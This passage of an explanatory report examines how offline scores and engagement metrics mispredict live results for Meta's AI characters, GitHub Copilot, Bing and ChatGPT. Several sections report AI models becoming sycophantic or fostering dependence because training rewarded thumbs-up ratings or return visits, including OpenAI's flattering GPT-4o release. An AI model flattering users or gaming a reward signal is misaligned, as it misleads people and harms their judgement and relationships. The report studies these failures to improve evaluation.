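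After this failure, the team decided to keep win rates below 65 per cent, and ideally around 60. The evidence for that limit is weak. Version 11 had already exceeded it and done well. Nie and colleagues say the later versions stayed within it, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1 per cent on user conversations and the largest gain in breadth of any version. Their other rule, to watch for a large gap between the two win rates, has better support, because version 12 had a gap of 27 points and no other version had more than 11. But one failure is not enough to show how large a gap has to be before it signals a problem.

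The table also allows a rough calculation of how well the win rate on user conversations predicted the live results:

| Correlation of user win rate with | All eight versions | Without version 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in breadth | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Change in depth | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The win rate appears to predict breadth well when version 12 is left out, but a company most needs an offline score to detect failures like version 12. The live results also include changes other than better conversation. Version 9 let characters draw pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7 per cent over a text-only version and accounts for roughly all of version 9's gain.

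Nie and colleagues also tried reward models that predicted user signals, such as a thumbs up or another message within ten minutes, but decided not to train the characters directly on these. People often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, so a model trained on thumbs up would learn to flatter. Han and colleagues' chatbot had learned to say goodbye for much the same reason.

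### Three links between a score and a live result

Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tried to predict engagement with another conversational assistant at Meta. They divide the problem into three alignments, each of which has to hold:

1. The behaviour that a model learns to predict must go together with the outcome of the live test. Their model predicted whether a user would start a new session within six hours of the last one ending, while the live tests measured engagement over seven days.
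2. The model must respond to real differences between candidates, including behaviour unlike anything in its training data.
3. The test conversations, and the method for turning scores into a predicted live effect, must preserve the differences that appear among real users.

Improving the final formula cannot make up for choosing the wrong user behaviour to measure. For example, a user might return within six hours because the assistant was helpful or because its answer didn't work. In version 12 of Meta's characters, the second alignment failed because the reward model wrongly scored a kind of answer that was new to it.

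Li and colleagues had each candidate answer 4,832 saved prompts, and their model scored the answers. The raw score is the difference between the candidate's average score and the current version's. A formula combined the raw score with three other facts known before the live test, including whether the candidate was in a higher or lower capability tier than the current version. They fixed the formula in advance and compared its predictions with the results of later experiments.

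The formula made a call only when the interval around its prediction excluded zero. If it made $P$ calls, the live tests found $O$ significant effects, and $C$ of the calls matched a significant effect in the same direction, then its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is

$$F_1=\frac{2C}{P+O}$$

F1 is therefore high only when most calls are right and the formula misses few real effects. The main test covered 113 comparisons from eight experiments, in which the live tests found 68 significant effects. The raw score made 72 calls, with 24 right and 31 in the wrong direction, for an F1 of 34.3 per cent. The combined formula made 75 calls, with 58 right and none in the wrong direction, for an F1 of 81.1 per cent.

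Most of this improvement came from the tier term, as separating the comparisons makes clear:

| Comparison | Score | Correct calls | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers (35) | Raw | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| | Combined | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| Same tier (78) | Raw | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| | Combined | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

Of the 34 extra correct calls, 32 were in comparisons between tiers. An earlier batch of 90 comparisons included 22 between tiers, and the raw score got the direction wrong in all 22. The formula repeated those errors without the tier term, and got all 22 right with the tier term alone. Engineers would have known the candidates' tiers without scoring any conversations. But tier alone would not have been a usable rule, because its margin of error, estimated from earlier experiments, was too wide to support any calls.

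Within a tier, the formula's advantage over the raw score was only 3.7 points. Li and colleagues do not consider this advantage established, because it ranged from nothing to 11.1 points when they repeatedly resampled the experiments. The within-tier result matters because Meta mainly uses the formula to choose between versions saved during training and between sets of instructions for the model, and most of those comparisons are within one tier. In within-tier comparisons, the formula predicted 25 of the 33 effects that the live tests found, and made 17 other predictions that the live tests did not confirm. That is accurate enough for deciding what to test first, which is the use Li and colleagues recommend.

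This is stronger evidence than a correlation calculated afterwards, because the predictions were fixed before the experiments. But Li and colleagues decided to separate the tiers only after they knew the results. Many of the 113 comparisons also share a control group, so they are not independent tests.

Five other offline evaluators at Meta, a mix of LLM judges and rule-based checks, did worse. On a different set of 157 comparisons, the best of them had an F1 of 46.7 per cent, and one made no correct predictions. The combined approach had an F1 of 72.4 per cent on the same set, and the raw score 55.0 per cent.

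Longer test conversations may help. In another experiment, Li and colleagues chose 250 conversations at important moments and had a simulated user continue each for three turns. Scoring these gave an F1 of 79.8 per cent, compared with 77.6 per cent for single answers in 5,000 conversations. However, they had picked this set-up because it did best on the same data, and in a broader comparison the effect of continuing conversations could have been anywhere from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 24.

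### Twenty versions of a coding assistant

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept a suggestion, dismiss it or ignore it. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, describe how Microsoft replaced three separate models with one, in two phases. Twenty candidates completed a live test. The team compared the results with five offline benchmarks:

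- Simulation Tests replay recorded editing sessions and score the model's suggestions.
- Augmented HumanEval removes some code, has the model fill the gap and runs tests on the result.
- Output View Kind counts the kinds of suggestion a model makes and how often it makes none.
- Pseudo-Online Evaluation takes suggestions that programmers had accepted or rejected, and has an LLM judge estimate how they would have reacted to the new model's suggestion.
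- Qualitative Must-Haves consists of 19 cases that earlier models had got wrong.

These are some of the rank correlations between benchmark scores and live results. "Code kept" is the number of accepted characters that remained after five minutes.

| Benchmark score | Live result | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
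| Augmented HumanEval, several lines | Code kept | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Output View Kind, no suggestion made | Code kept | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation, acceptances per rejection | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Qualitative Must-Haves | Accepted suggestions | – | 0.07 |

None of these correlations was significant after the team adjusted for the number they had tested. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks, because each correlation was calculated from only eight to ten experiments. With ten experiments, a true correlation of 0.5 would reach significance only about three times in ten, even without the adjustment.

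Candidates that did better on Simulation Tests tended to have more suggestions dismissed. Gong and colleagues think scores on these tests may partly reflect how often a model makes suggestions, just as some of TREC's scores for push notifications rewarded systems for sending more of them. The benchmark built from programmers' past reactions agreed better with the live tests. Candidates that it predicted would get more acceptances per rejection had fewer dismissals in both phases, although in the second phase the interval was wide enough to include no relationship.

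### The same model in a different editor

Suggestions also depend on the client, the part of the code editor that controls when the model runs and how its suggestions appear. When Microsoft tested its final model with the existing client, dismissals rose by 12 per cent compared with the older models. It then tested the same model with four changes to the client, and dismissals fell by 10 per cent.

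One of the four client changes seems to have made most of the difference. If a programmer ignored a suggestion, the client could show the same suggestion again in another form. In a further comparison, Microsoft stopped these repeats for half of the users and kept the model and the other three client changes the same for everyone.

| Live test of the final model | Change in dismissals | Margin of error |
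|---|---|---|
| Existing client, compared with the older models | +12.2% | ±12.2 points |
| Four client changes, compared with the older models | −10.1% | ±9.9 points |
| Repeats blocked, compared with repeats allowed | −22.4% | ±8.9 points |

Neither of the first two results is significant after adjustment for the 12 outcomes that Microsoft measured, so the reversal might partly be chance. The 22 per cent fall from blocking repeats is very unlikely to be chance. Because the model and its offline scores were the same in all three tests, no benchmark that scores only the model's output could have predicted both the rise and the fall.

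The final model also did better offline, solving 82.3 per cent of the Augmented HumanEval tasks with several missing lines, up from 75.9 per cent for its predecessor. But in the live test with the existing client, programmers kept 12 per cent less code after five minutes. Part of the discrepancy arises because the live test compared the new model with two older models working together, one of which specialised in completing code, while the offline test left that specialist out.

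### When the candidates are too much alike

A correlation is usually weaker within a group of similar people or systems than across the whole population, an effect statisticians call range restriction. For example, height matters a great deal in basketball, but it predicts much less about who is best among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall.

Microsoft's process for choosing candidates produces this kind of group. In the later part of the project, the team first tried each saved version of a model on the 19 must-have cases. The versions that did well went on to the other four benchmarks, staff tried the best of those in their own work, and only the versions that passed this stage reached the public. The correlations also leave out four candidates whose live tests the team stopped early, mostly because the results were clearly bad. The benchmarks may have been very good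 at removing poor models, but these correlations cannot show it because few poor models are left in the data.

The size of the effect follows from how a correlation works. Suppose the live result rises in a straight line with the offline score, plus some noise. The square of the correlation, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in live results that the score accounts for. With a correlation of 0.95, that share is 0.9025, and noise makes up the remaining 0.0975. Now suppose a company tests only candidates whose scores are a fifth as spread out. The variation due to the score shrinks to a twenty-fifth, or 0.0361, but the noise stays the same. The score now accounts for only 27 per cent of the variation, which is a correlation of 0.52. In general, if the spread shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was, the new correlation is

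$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

| Spread of scores, compared with the full range | Starting from 0.95 | Starting from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| A fifth | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| A tenth | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The score's errors are the same size as before, but the score is less useful because the differences between the candidates are now small compared with those errors. This probably also explains part of an earlier result about chatbots, in which the ranking of seven systems through the API matched their ranking on the website closely when their scores were far apart and hardly at all when their scores were close together.

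### How much of the disagreement this explains

Meta's correlation of 0.95 probably came from versions that differed a lot. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from their chart, so the differences can only be estimated roughly. If each of the ten live tests was about as large as their later one, chance alone would make the measured change in hearts vary by about 4.5 per cent. A correlation of 0.95 is possible only if noise accounts for little of the variation, so the measured changes must have had a standard deviation of at least 14 per cent. That is more than the 9.7 per cent gain of the moderate version. Among candidates that differed by only a few per cent, the same score would have had a much lower correlation with the live results.

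The Copilot results could mean that the benchmarks are poor predictors, or that they work well over a wider range of candidates than the ones that reached users. If screening had cut the spread of scores to a fifth, a correlation of 0.30 among the candidates that reached users would correspond to 0.84 among all of them. But nobody knows how far screening narrowed the range, because the rejected candidates never had a live test.

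Li and colleagues' data allow a better check, because the score, the assistant and the live outcome stay the same while the size of the differences between candidates varies. If range restriction were the main problem, the raw score should predict the live outcome better between tiers, where candidates differ more, than within a tier. In the earliest experiments it did, with an F1 of 82.6 per cent between tiers and 71.8 per cent within them. Of the 64 between-tier predictions, 57 were correct.

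In the 22 later comparisons, where every call was in the wrong direction, the differences in raw score were unusually large. All were above 0.43, while nine tenths of the earlier differences between tiers had been below about 0.16. Range restriction implies that large differences should be the easiest to call. But the earliest experiments had included eight comparisons with similarly large differences, and none of the seven calls based on raw score was right. Beyond some point, a higher score went with lower engagement, so the relationship was not the straight line that the formula for range restriction assumes.

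Version 12 of Meta's characters fits the same pattern, with the highest win rate on user conversations and the only clear fall in engagement. Training had pushed its score up. Li and colleagues do not say whether anyone had trained their candidates towards the raw score, so those candidates may just have behaved in ways that were absent from the scoring model's training data. In both cases, an exceptionally good offline score should have made the developers more suspicious.

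The reports also differ in how closely the offline measure resembled the live outcome it was used to predict. Han and colleagues used a model of hearts offline, and their live outcome was also hearts. For Meta's characters, win rates based on annotators' preferences were used to predict how often people would come back and how much they would write. Most of Copilot's benchmarks tested whether a suggestion was good, while the live tests recorded whether a programmer wanted it at that moment. These differences probably explain at least as much of the disagreement as range restriction does. Four reports are too few to separate the two causes, especially because the hearts model, which had the easiest target, was also tested on versions that seem to have differed widely.

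A company could measure the effect of screening by sending a few randomly chosen candidates to small live tests, including some that scored badly and some that scored suspiciously well. Some users would have a worse assistant for a week, and the company would still need to exclude unsafe versions. But it would learn how well its offline scores predict live results for the candidates it normally rejects, and at what point a higher score no longer predicts a better result.

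## What engagement metrics reward, in search and in assistants

Meta's live tests of its AI characters measured how often people used the characters and how much they wrote to them. Both are engagement metrics, which count use without recording whether it helped the user. Search companies relied on these metrics long before chat assistants existed, and an accident at Bing showed how misleading they can be.

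### A bug that raised revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test in which a bug gave some Bing users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent, and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. Two of the main goals executives had set for Bing were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so the bug would have counted as a large improvement if judged by these figures.

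People searched more because their first searches had failed. They clicked on more ads because the ads were now more relevant than the results around them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into its factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}}=\frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

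A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The change being tested in an A/B test can't affect the number of users, because engineers decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session should usually fall when search improves, because people find what they want sooner, but they also fall when people give up. Sessions per user should rise when search improves, because satisfied people come back. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of the score it used to judge experiments.

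An invented example shows how the total can hide the damage:

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 1,000 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 16,000 |
| Poor results, first month | 1,000 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 17,940 |
| Poor results, some months later | 1,000 | 6.5 | 2.3 | 14,950 |

In the first month the total is 12 per cent above normal, although people have already begun to visit less often. It drops below normal only after sessions per user have fallen by 13 per cent, and most A/B tests would have ended by then.

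Usage counts can also rise when users' behaviour hasn't changed. In another Bing test, engineers added code that slightly slowed the page after each click, and recorded clicks went up. Many browsers cancel the message that records a click as soon as the user leaves the page, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive.

### A good measure that rarely moves

Sessions per user has a practical weakness. If each group has $n$ users, the 95 per cent interval around a percentage change is roughly

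$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{2}\;\frac{CV}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $CV$, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A longer test brings in more users, which normally narrows the interval. But Kohavi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of sessions per user grew faster than the mean, which cancelled the benefit. Suppose a test has 100,000 users in each group after a week and a $CV$ of 1.0. The interval is about 0.9 per cent either way. If the test has 200,000 users in each group after a month but the $CV$ has risen to 1.4, the interval is still about 0.9 per cent. To detect a smaller change, engineers have to put more users into the test each day.

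*Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes how Bing compared this measure with others. Its analysts collected more than 100 past experiments and labelled each one good or bad for users. To choose the label, the owner of each experiment and a panel of analysts reviewed user studies, feedback and whatever other evidence they had. They did not just check whether Bing had adopted the change, because Bing ran some experiments only to learn about users and adopted some changes that users would never notice.

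They then scored each metric by how often it agreed with the labels. Let $N^+$ be the number of experiments in which the metric rose significantly when the label was good or fell significantly when it was bad, and let $N^-$ be the number in which it did the opposite. With $N$ experiments in all,

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\max(N^+,N^-)}{N}$$

Taking the larger number allows for metrics on which lower is better, such as loading time.

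| Metric | Direction that went with a better experience | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of queries with a click on a web result | Up | Among the highest |
| Queries per user and per session | Down | In between |
| Share of queries with a click on an ad | Down | In between |
| Sessions per user | Up, in theory | Lowest |

The bug therefore fit a wider pattern. When queries or ad clicks changed significantly, a rise more often indicated worse search than better search.

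A metric gets credit only when it changes significantly, and sessions per user rarely did. Its low score therefore means that it missed most good and bad changes, not that it moved in the wrong direction. Dmitriev and Wu explain that few people change how often they visit a search engine within a short test.

A small change in a metric's definition could greatly improve its agreement with the labels. Bing had been measuring the time until a user's first click. When analysts instead measured the time until the first click from which the user did not return for at least 30 seconds, agreement with the labels tripled and disagreement stayed the same. The new metric is still wrong for people who read the answer on the results page and never click. The labels are also biased, because the analysts had picked experiments they found interesting and the reviewers had seen the existing metrics.

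A company without such a history can test a metric by deliberately making its system worse, a method Thomas and colleagues recommend and call controlled degradation. Because engineers choose how much damage to do, they can test how sensitive the metric is as well as whether it moves in the right direction. For example, they might delay results by 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.4 seconds to see whether the metric responds in proportion or only beyond some threshold. The Bing bug was an accidental test of this kind, and the query and revenue metrics failed it.

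An invented example shows how differences between levels of aggregation, like Bing's 20 per cent, can arise. One heavy user of an assistant rates 100 answers and likes 90. Nine other people rate one answer each, and three of them like theirs. Overall, 85 per cent of the ratings are positive, but the average person likes only 39 per cent of the answers they rate. A company that counts by message or by conversation gives the most weight to the people who use its assistant most, and so to anyone who has become dependent on it.

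### Effects that take months to appear

Google had a similar problem with advertising. Search ad revenue is roughly the number of ads shown, times the chance that a person clicks on each, times the price of a click. If Google showed 20 per cent more ads and people at first clicked on each one 5 per cent less often, revenue would rise by 14 per cent. But if people learned to ignore ads after months of poor ones, and clicked on each 20 per cent less often than before the change, revenue would be 4 per cent below where it started.

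In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured this learning by giving both groups in an A/B test the same version at the end. Any difference that remained had to come from what the groups had experienced earlier. Just running the test for months does not work well, because the difference between the groups then combines what people have learned with the immediate effect of the new version, which drifts with the seasons and with other changes to the system.

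The first design can't measure this learning until the test is over. In a second design, Google also showed the new version to a different random group of people each day. These people saw the old version on all other days. Comparing each day's group with people who had seen the new version for weeks measures the learning while the test is still running, because both groups see the same ads that day.

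These studies usually lasted about three months. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked on, and of the pages those ads led to. Google used these findings to build a formula that predicts long-run effects from short-run measurements. Google also halved the number of ads on mobile search over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

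This is a success for long-run measurement, but it still measured engagement, in this case people's willingness to click on ads. It worked because people who had seen bad ads learned to avoid them. The same method would be much less reassuring for a product that people can learn to want more of even as it harms them.

### What a long conversation means

A long conversation with an assistant may mean that the user is getting through a large piece of work, or that the assistant keeps misunderstanding and the user has to explain again. The user may also have opened the app out of habit, or may want company. A quick return to the assistant is just as ambiguous. Engagement with a search engine can also reflect either value or failure, but it rarely reflects emotional attachment.

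*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, contains some of the clearest examples of dependence. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using software that sorts and summarises them without showing them to staff. In one group of conversations, which ran from 40 to more than 300 exchanges, people asked Claude what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. Some worried about reaching their message limit. A metric that counts messages would rank these among Claude's most successful conversations.

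Such cases are a small part of total use. Severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis with little support, appeared in about one conversation in 300. More generally, dependence and value can produce the same count, so a company that sees the count rise cannot tell which has increased.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is a good test of whether users' reactions can be trusted, because researchers can switch it on and off. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it was. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the 11 models they tested took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time on average.

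They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn live chat with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
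|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the sycophantic model more and rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions 13 per cent higher. Some described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI and not a person, but it changed their judgment just as much.

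Cheng and colleagues also looked at messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who received the disapproving advice, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received the sycophantic advice.

These experiments compare approval with disapproval, without a neutral version. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore cannot show whether a sycophantic chat leaves someone worse off than no chat. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. "Likelihood of returning" was a survey answer, and nobody checked whether people came back.

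The second objection applies less to the imagined conflicts, because outside readers had already judged who was at fault. In those conflicts, people gave higher ratings to the answer that most readers would have called wrong. A company choosing between the two models by ratings, or by whether users intended to return, would have picked the sycophantic one. OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o, when thumbs-up ratings contributed to the release of a flattering version.

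### Ratings before and after regret

Sharma and colleagues looked for the same problem in ordinary use. They classified conversations by whether they could lead the user to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment, or let Claude make or script a personal decision. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down.

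| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of any of the three | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

A rating can only record harm that the user has noticed. Many of the people in the last row had noticed that something was wrong. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, usually to a partner or relative, and then told Claude that they regretted it or that "it wasn't me". But people who had come to believe in a conspiracy theory mostly still believed it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

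This evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious one. People discussing something personal might be more grateful for any reply, although the same pattern appeared in every subject area. The model that classified the conversations made mistakes. The share of rated conversations that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

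Developers have reason to care about these ratings because they have long trained assistants with reward models built on human feedback. Sharma and colleagues call these preference models. By 2023, research had shown that training on human feedback can encourage sycophancy. Developers have since added other training material, including examples generated from written principles for the assistant's behavior, but human feedback remains central. Some have also trained directly on users' reactions, as Meta did with love reactions.

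To find out whether a preference model shares users' taste for risky answers, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them. For each prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best from samples of different sizes. If a share $q$ of the answers are risky and the preference model always favours risky ones, the chance that it picks one from $N$ answers is

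$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With $q=0.2$, the chance rises from 20 per cent for a single answer to 59 per cent for four and more than 99 per cent for 32. If the preference model favours neither kind of answer, the chance stays at 20 per cent however many answers it chooses from.

Choosing from more answers did not change the share of risky ones much. This is better than the raw ratings suggest, but it also means that training with this preference model would not have reduced the problem. The prompts were artificial, and the grading model sometimes gave different grades to answers with no apparent difference.

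### A month with ChatGPT

None of this shows what heavy use does to people over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

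People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month and spent less time with other people. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and showed more signs of compulsive use. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores.

The trial was randomised, but participants chose how long to chat, so some may have chatted longer because they were having a bad month and felt lonely. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, so the trial included few people who used the chatbot heavily by choice. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group, but every participant had a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT was responsible.

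People randomly assigned the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned text, so a chatbot's design can increase its use. But among people who used it for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text. This advantage shrank as daily use increased.

Comparing at equal time favors the voice, because it leaves out any harm the voice caused by making people talk for longer. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to treat every increase in use as a warning. Time spent was a poor guide to whether the chatbot was helping or harming a person.

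### The case for counting engagement

The best argument for counting visits is that people mostly return to things that help them. Another Bing experiment supports this. A bug gave people a very bad experience, and their figures had still not fully recovered three months later. Bing could detect the harm without asking anyone for a rating.

The alternatives also provide little data. Amazon's and Meta's users reacted to only a small share of answers, whereas return visits can be measured for every user. Ratings also have the same problem as engagement, since Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic model on both measures.

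Reliance is also not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill without losing control of their life. They accept that their ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. An adult who likes to talk over every decision with an assistant may know what they are doing, and a company needs strong evidence before overriding that preference for the person's own good.

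These arguments justify collecting engagement data, and a sudden fall in visits is worth investigating. They are much weaker reasons to train a model to raise visits, or to release whichever version gets the most. A version can get more visits because it is more useful, but training will also reinforce anything else that brings people back.

### Do return visits work for an assistant?

Bing's remedy was to stop rewarding extra queries and count return visits instead. Dmitriev and Wu state the assumption behind this, which is that a person's need for web search is constant. If so, someone who visits Bing more often must be taking searches away from a rival, presumably because Bing is better. The reasoning is easier to check if sessions are split once more:

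$$\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}=\text{needs}\times\text{share brought to this product}\times\text{sessions per need}$$

With a search engine, the number of needs depends mostly on the rest of a person's life. An assistant can change all three factors. In this invented example, three very different changes each raise a person's monthly sessions by 20 per cent:

| | Needs | Share brought to the assistant | Sessions per need | Sessions |
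|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 50% | 1.0 | 10 |
| The assistant becomes more useful | 20 | 60% | 1.0 | 12 |
| It fails more often, so people try again | 20 | 50% | 1.2 | 12 |
| The user stops deciding small things alone | 24 | 50% | 1.0 | 12 |

Kohavi and colleagues said they would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to identify tasks. Counting tasks would fix the third row of the table, because a repeated attempt at the same task would not count as another task. It would not distinguish a more useful assistant from a more dependent user, since both produce 12 tasks. Extra needs are not always a bad sign. Someone may start learning Spanish because an assistant has made it easy to practise.

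Return visits should therefore be the most reliable measure of usefulness where something outside the product limits how much people need it. An accountant has a certain number of tax returns to prepare, and if she brings more of them to one assistant, the assistant is probably helping. The measure is least reliable for companionship, reassurance and personal advice, where the assistant can influence how often people feel the need to ask. A company that counts both kinds of visits together could mistake growing dependence for an improvement in the assistant.

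Google's method of giving both groups the same version at the end of a test could show that a month with a flattering assistant had changed how often people came back. But trust the assistant had earned would also last beyond the test, so the method measures how much people have changed without showing whether the change was good for them.

Bing's labelled experiments offer a more promising approach. A developer could collect past updates that reviewers have judged good or bad for users, and add a deliberately sycophantic version tested on people who had agreed to take part. If return visits rise with the sycophantic version, the developer knows not to rely on them for that kind of conversation. Cheng and colleagues' live chats come close to this test, and participants were more likely to say they would return to the sycophantic version. It is not known whether actual visits over several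 weeks would also rise.

The labels would have to come from more than users' immediate reactions. Asking people a month later whether they would send the same message again would reveal some regrets. It would miss people who still hold a false belief, so someone else would have to check the advice.

A developer could also randomise how much people use an assistant, which the trial by OpenAI and MIT did not do. The developer could offer some volunteers a daily limit or a week's break, then compare their work, mood and time spent with friends to those of volunteers who carried on as usual. Heavy users might refuse to take part, just as programmers in METR's later trial became unwilling to work without AI. Among those who agreed, the comparison would show whether the extra use had been helping them, which visit counts cannot show.

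## Model releases that passed their tests and failed users

Cheng and colleagues' participants said they would return to a sycophantic model, but nobody checked whether they did. In April 2025, OpenAI gave a sycophantic version of GPT-4o to some ChatGPT users in an ordinary A/B test. Those users came back more often, and OpenAI released it to everyone.

Outsiders learn about such failures from press investigations and company postmortems. Like case reports in medicine, these accounts can show that a failure is possible, and perhaps how it happens, but not how common it is. Companies also tend to explain failures that users have already complained about, so nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

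### A reward for thumbs up

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. Teams test many small changes separately, then combine them. Training uses several reward signals, each with its own weight.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how ChatGPT remembers past conversations, and used fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

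Two harmless changes can together cause this kind of failure. In an invented example, someone asks whether to put their savings into a café, and the model writes a candid answer and a flattering one. Two new signals, each given 15 per cent of the total weight, both happen to favour the flattering answer.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Each new signal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
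| Total with one new signal | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Total with both | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Training still favours the candid answer when either new signal is added alone, but it favours the flattering one when both are added, because their combined weight then exceeds 29 per cent. A team that tested the signals one at a time would have had no warning of this change.

### Good scores and a bad feeling

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation for *The New York Times*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests that followed, a version known internally as HH did best. According to four employees, users preferred its answers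 and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI's managers relied on good metrics over a few experts' impressions.

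OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that the company published no new benchmark scores, because the improvements were hard to quantify. Users immediately complained about the model's flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

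That version, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. If both versions were among the five major updates to GPT-4o that OpenAI had released by then, two of the five were too flattering. With so few updates, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent.

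The *Times* also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases are a strong reason to investigate, but they can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without the rate among similar people who did not use ChatGPT, this estimate doesn't show how many were ill because of ChatGPT.

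### Which check could have caught it

The simplest safeguard would have been an offline test for sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process lacked. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for the model, already required the assistant to help users and "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", Fortune reported. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

A test for flattery doesn't have to depend on anyone's ratings. A tester could write two accounts of a quarrel between sisters, one from each sister's point of view, and show them to the model separately, asking each time whether the writer was right. A model that says yes to both is flattering at least one of them. The tester could repeat this with many quarrels and compare how often the old and new versions do it before releasing the new one.

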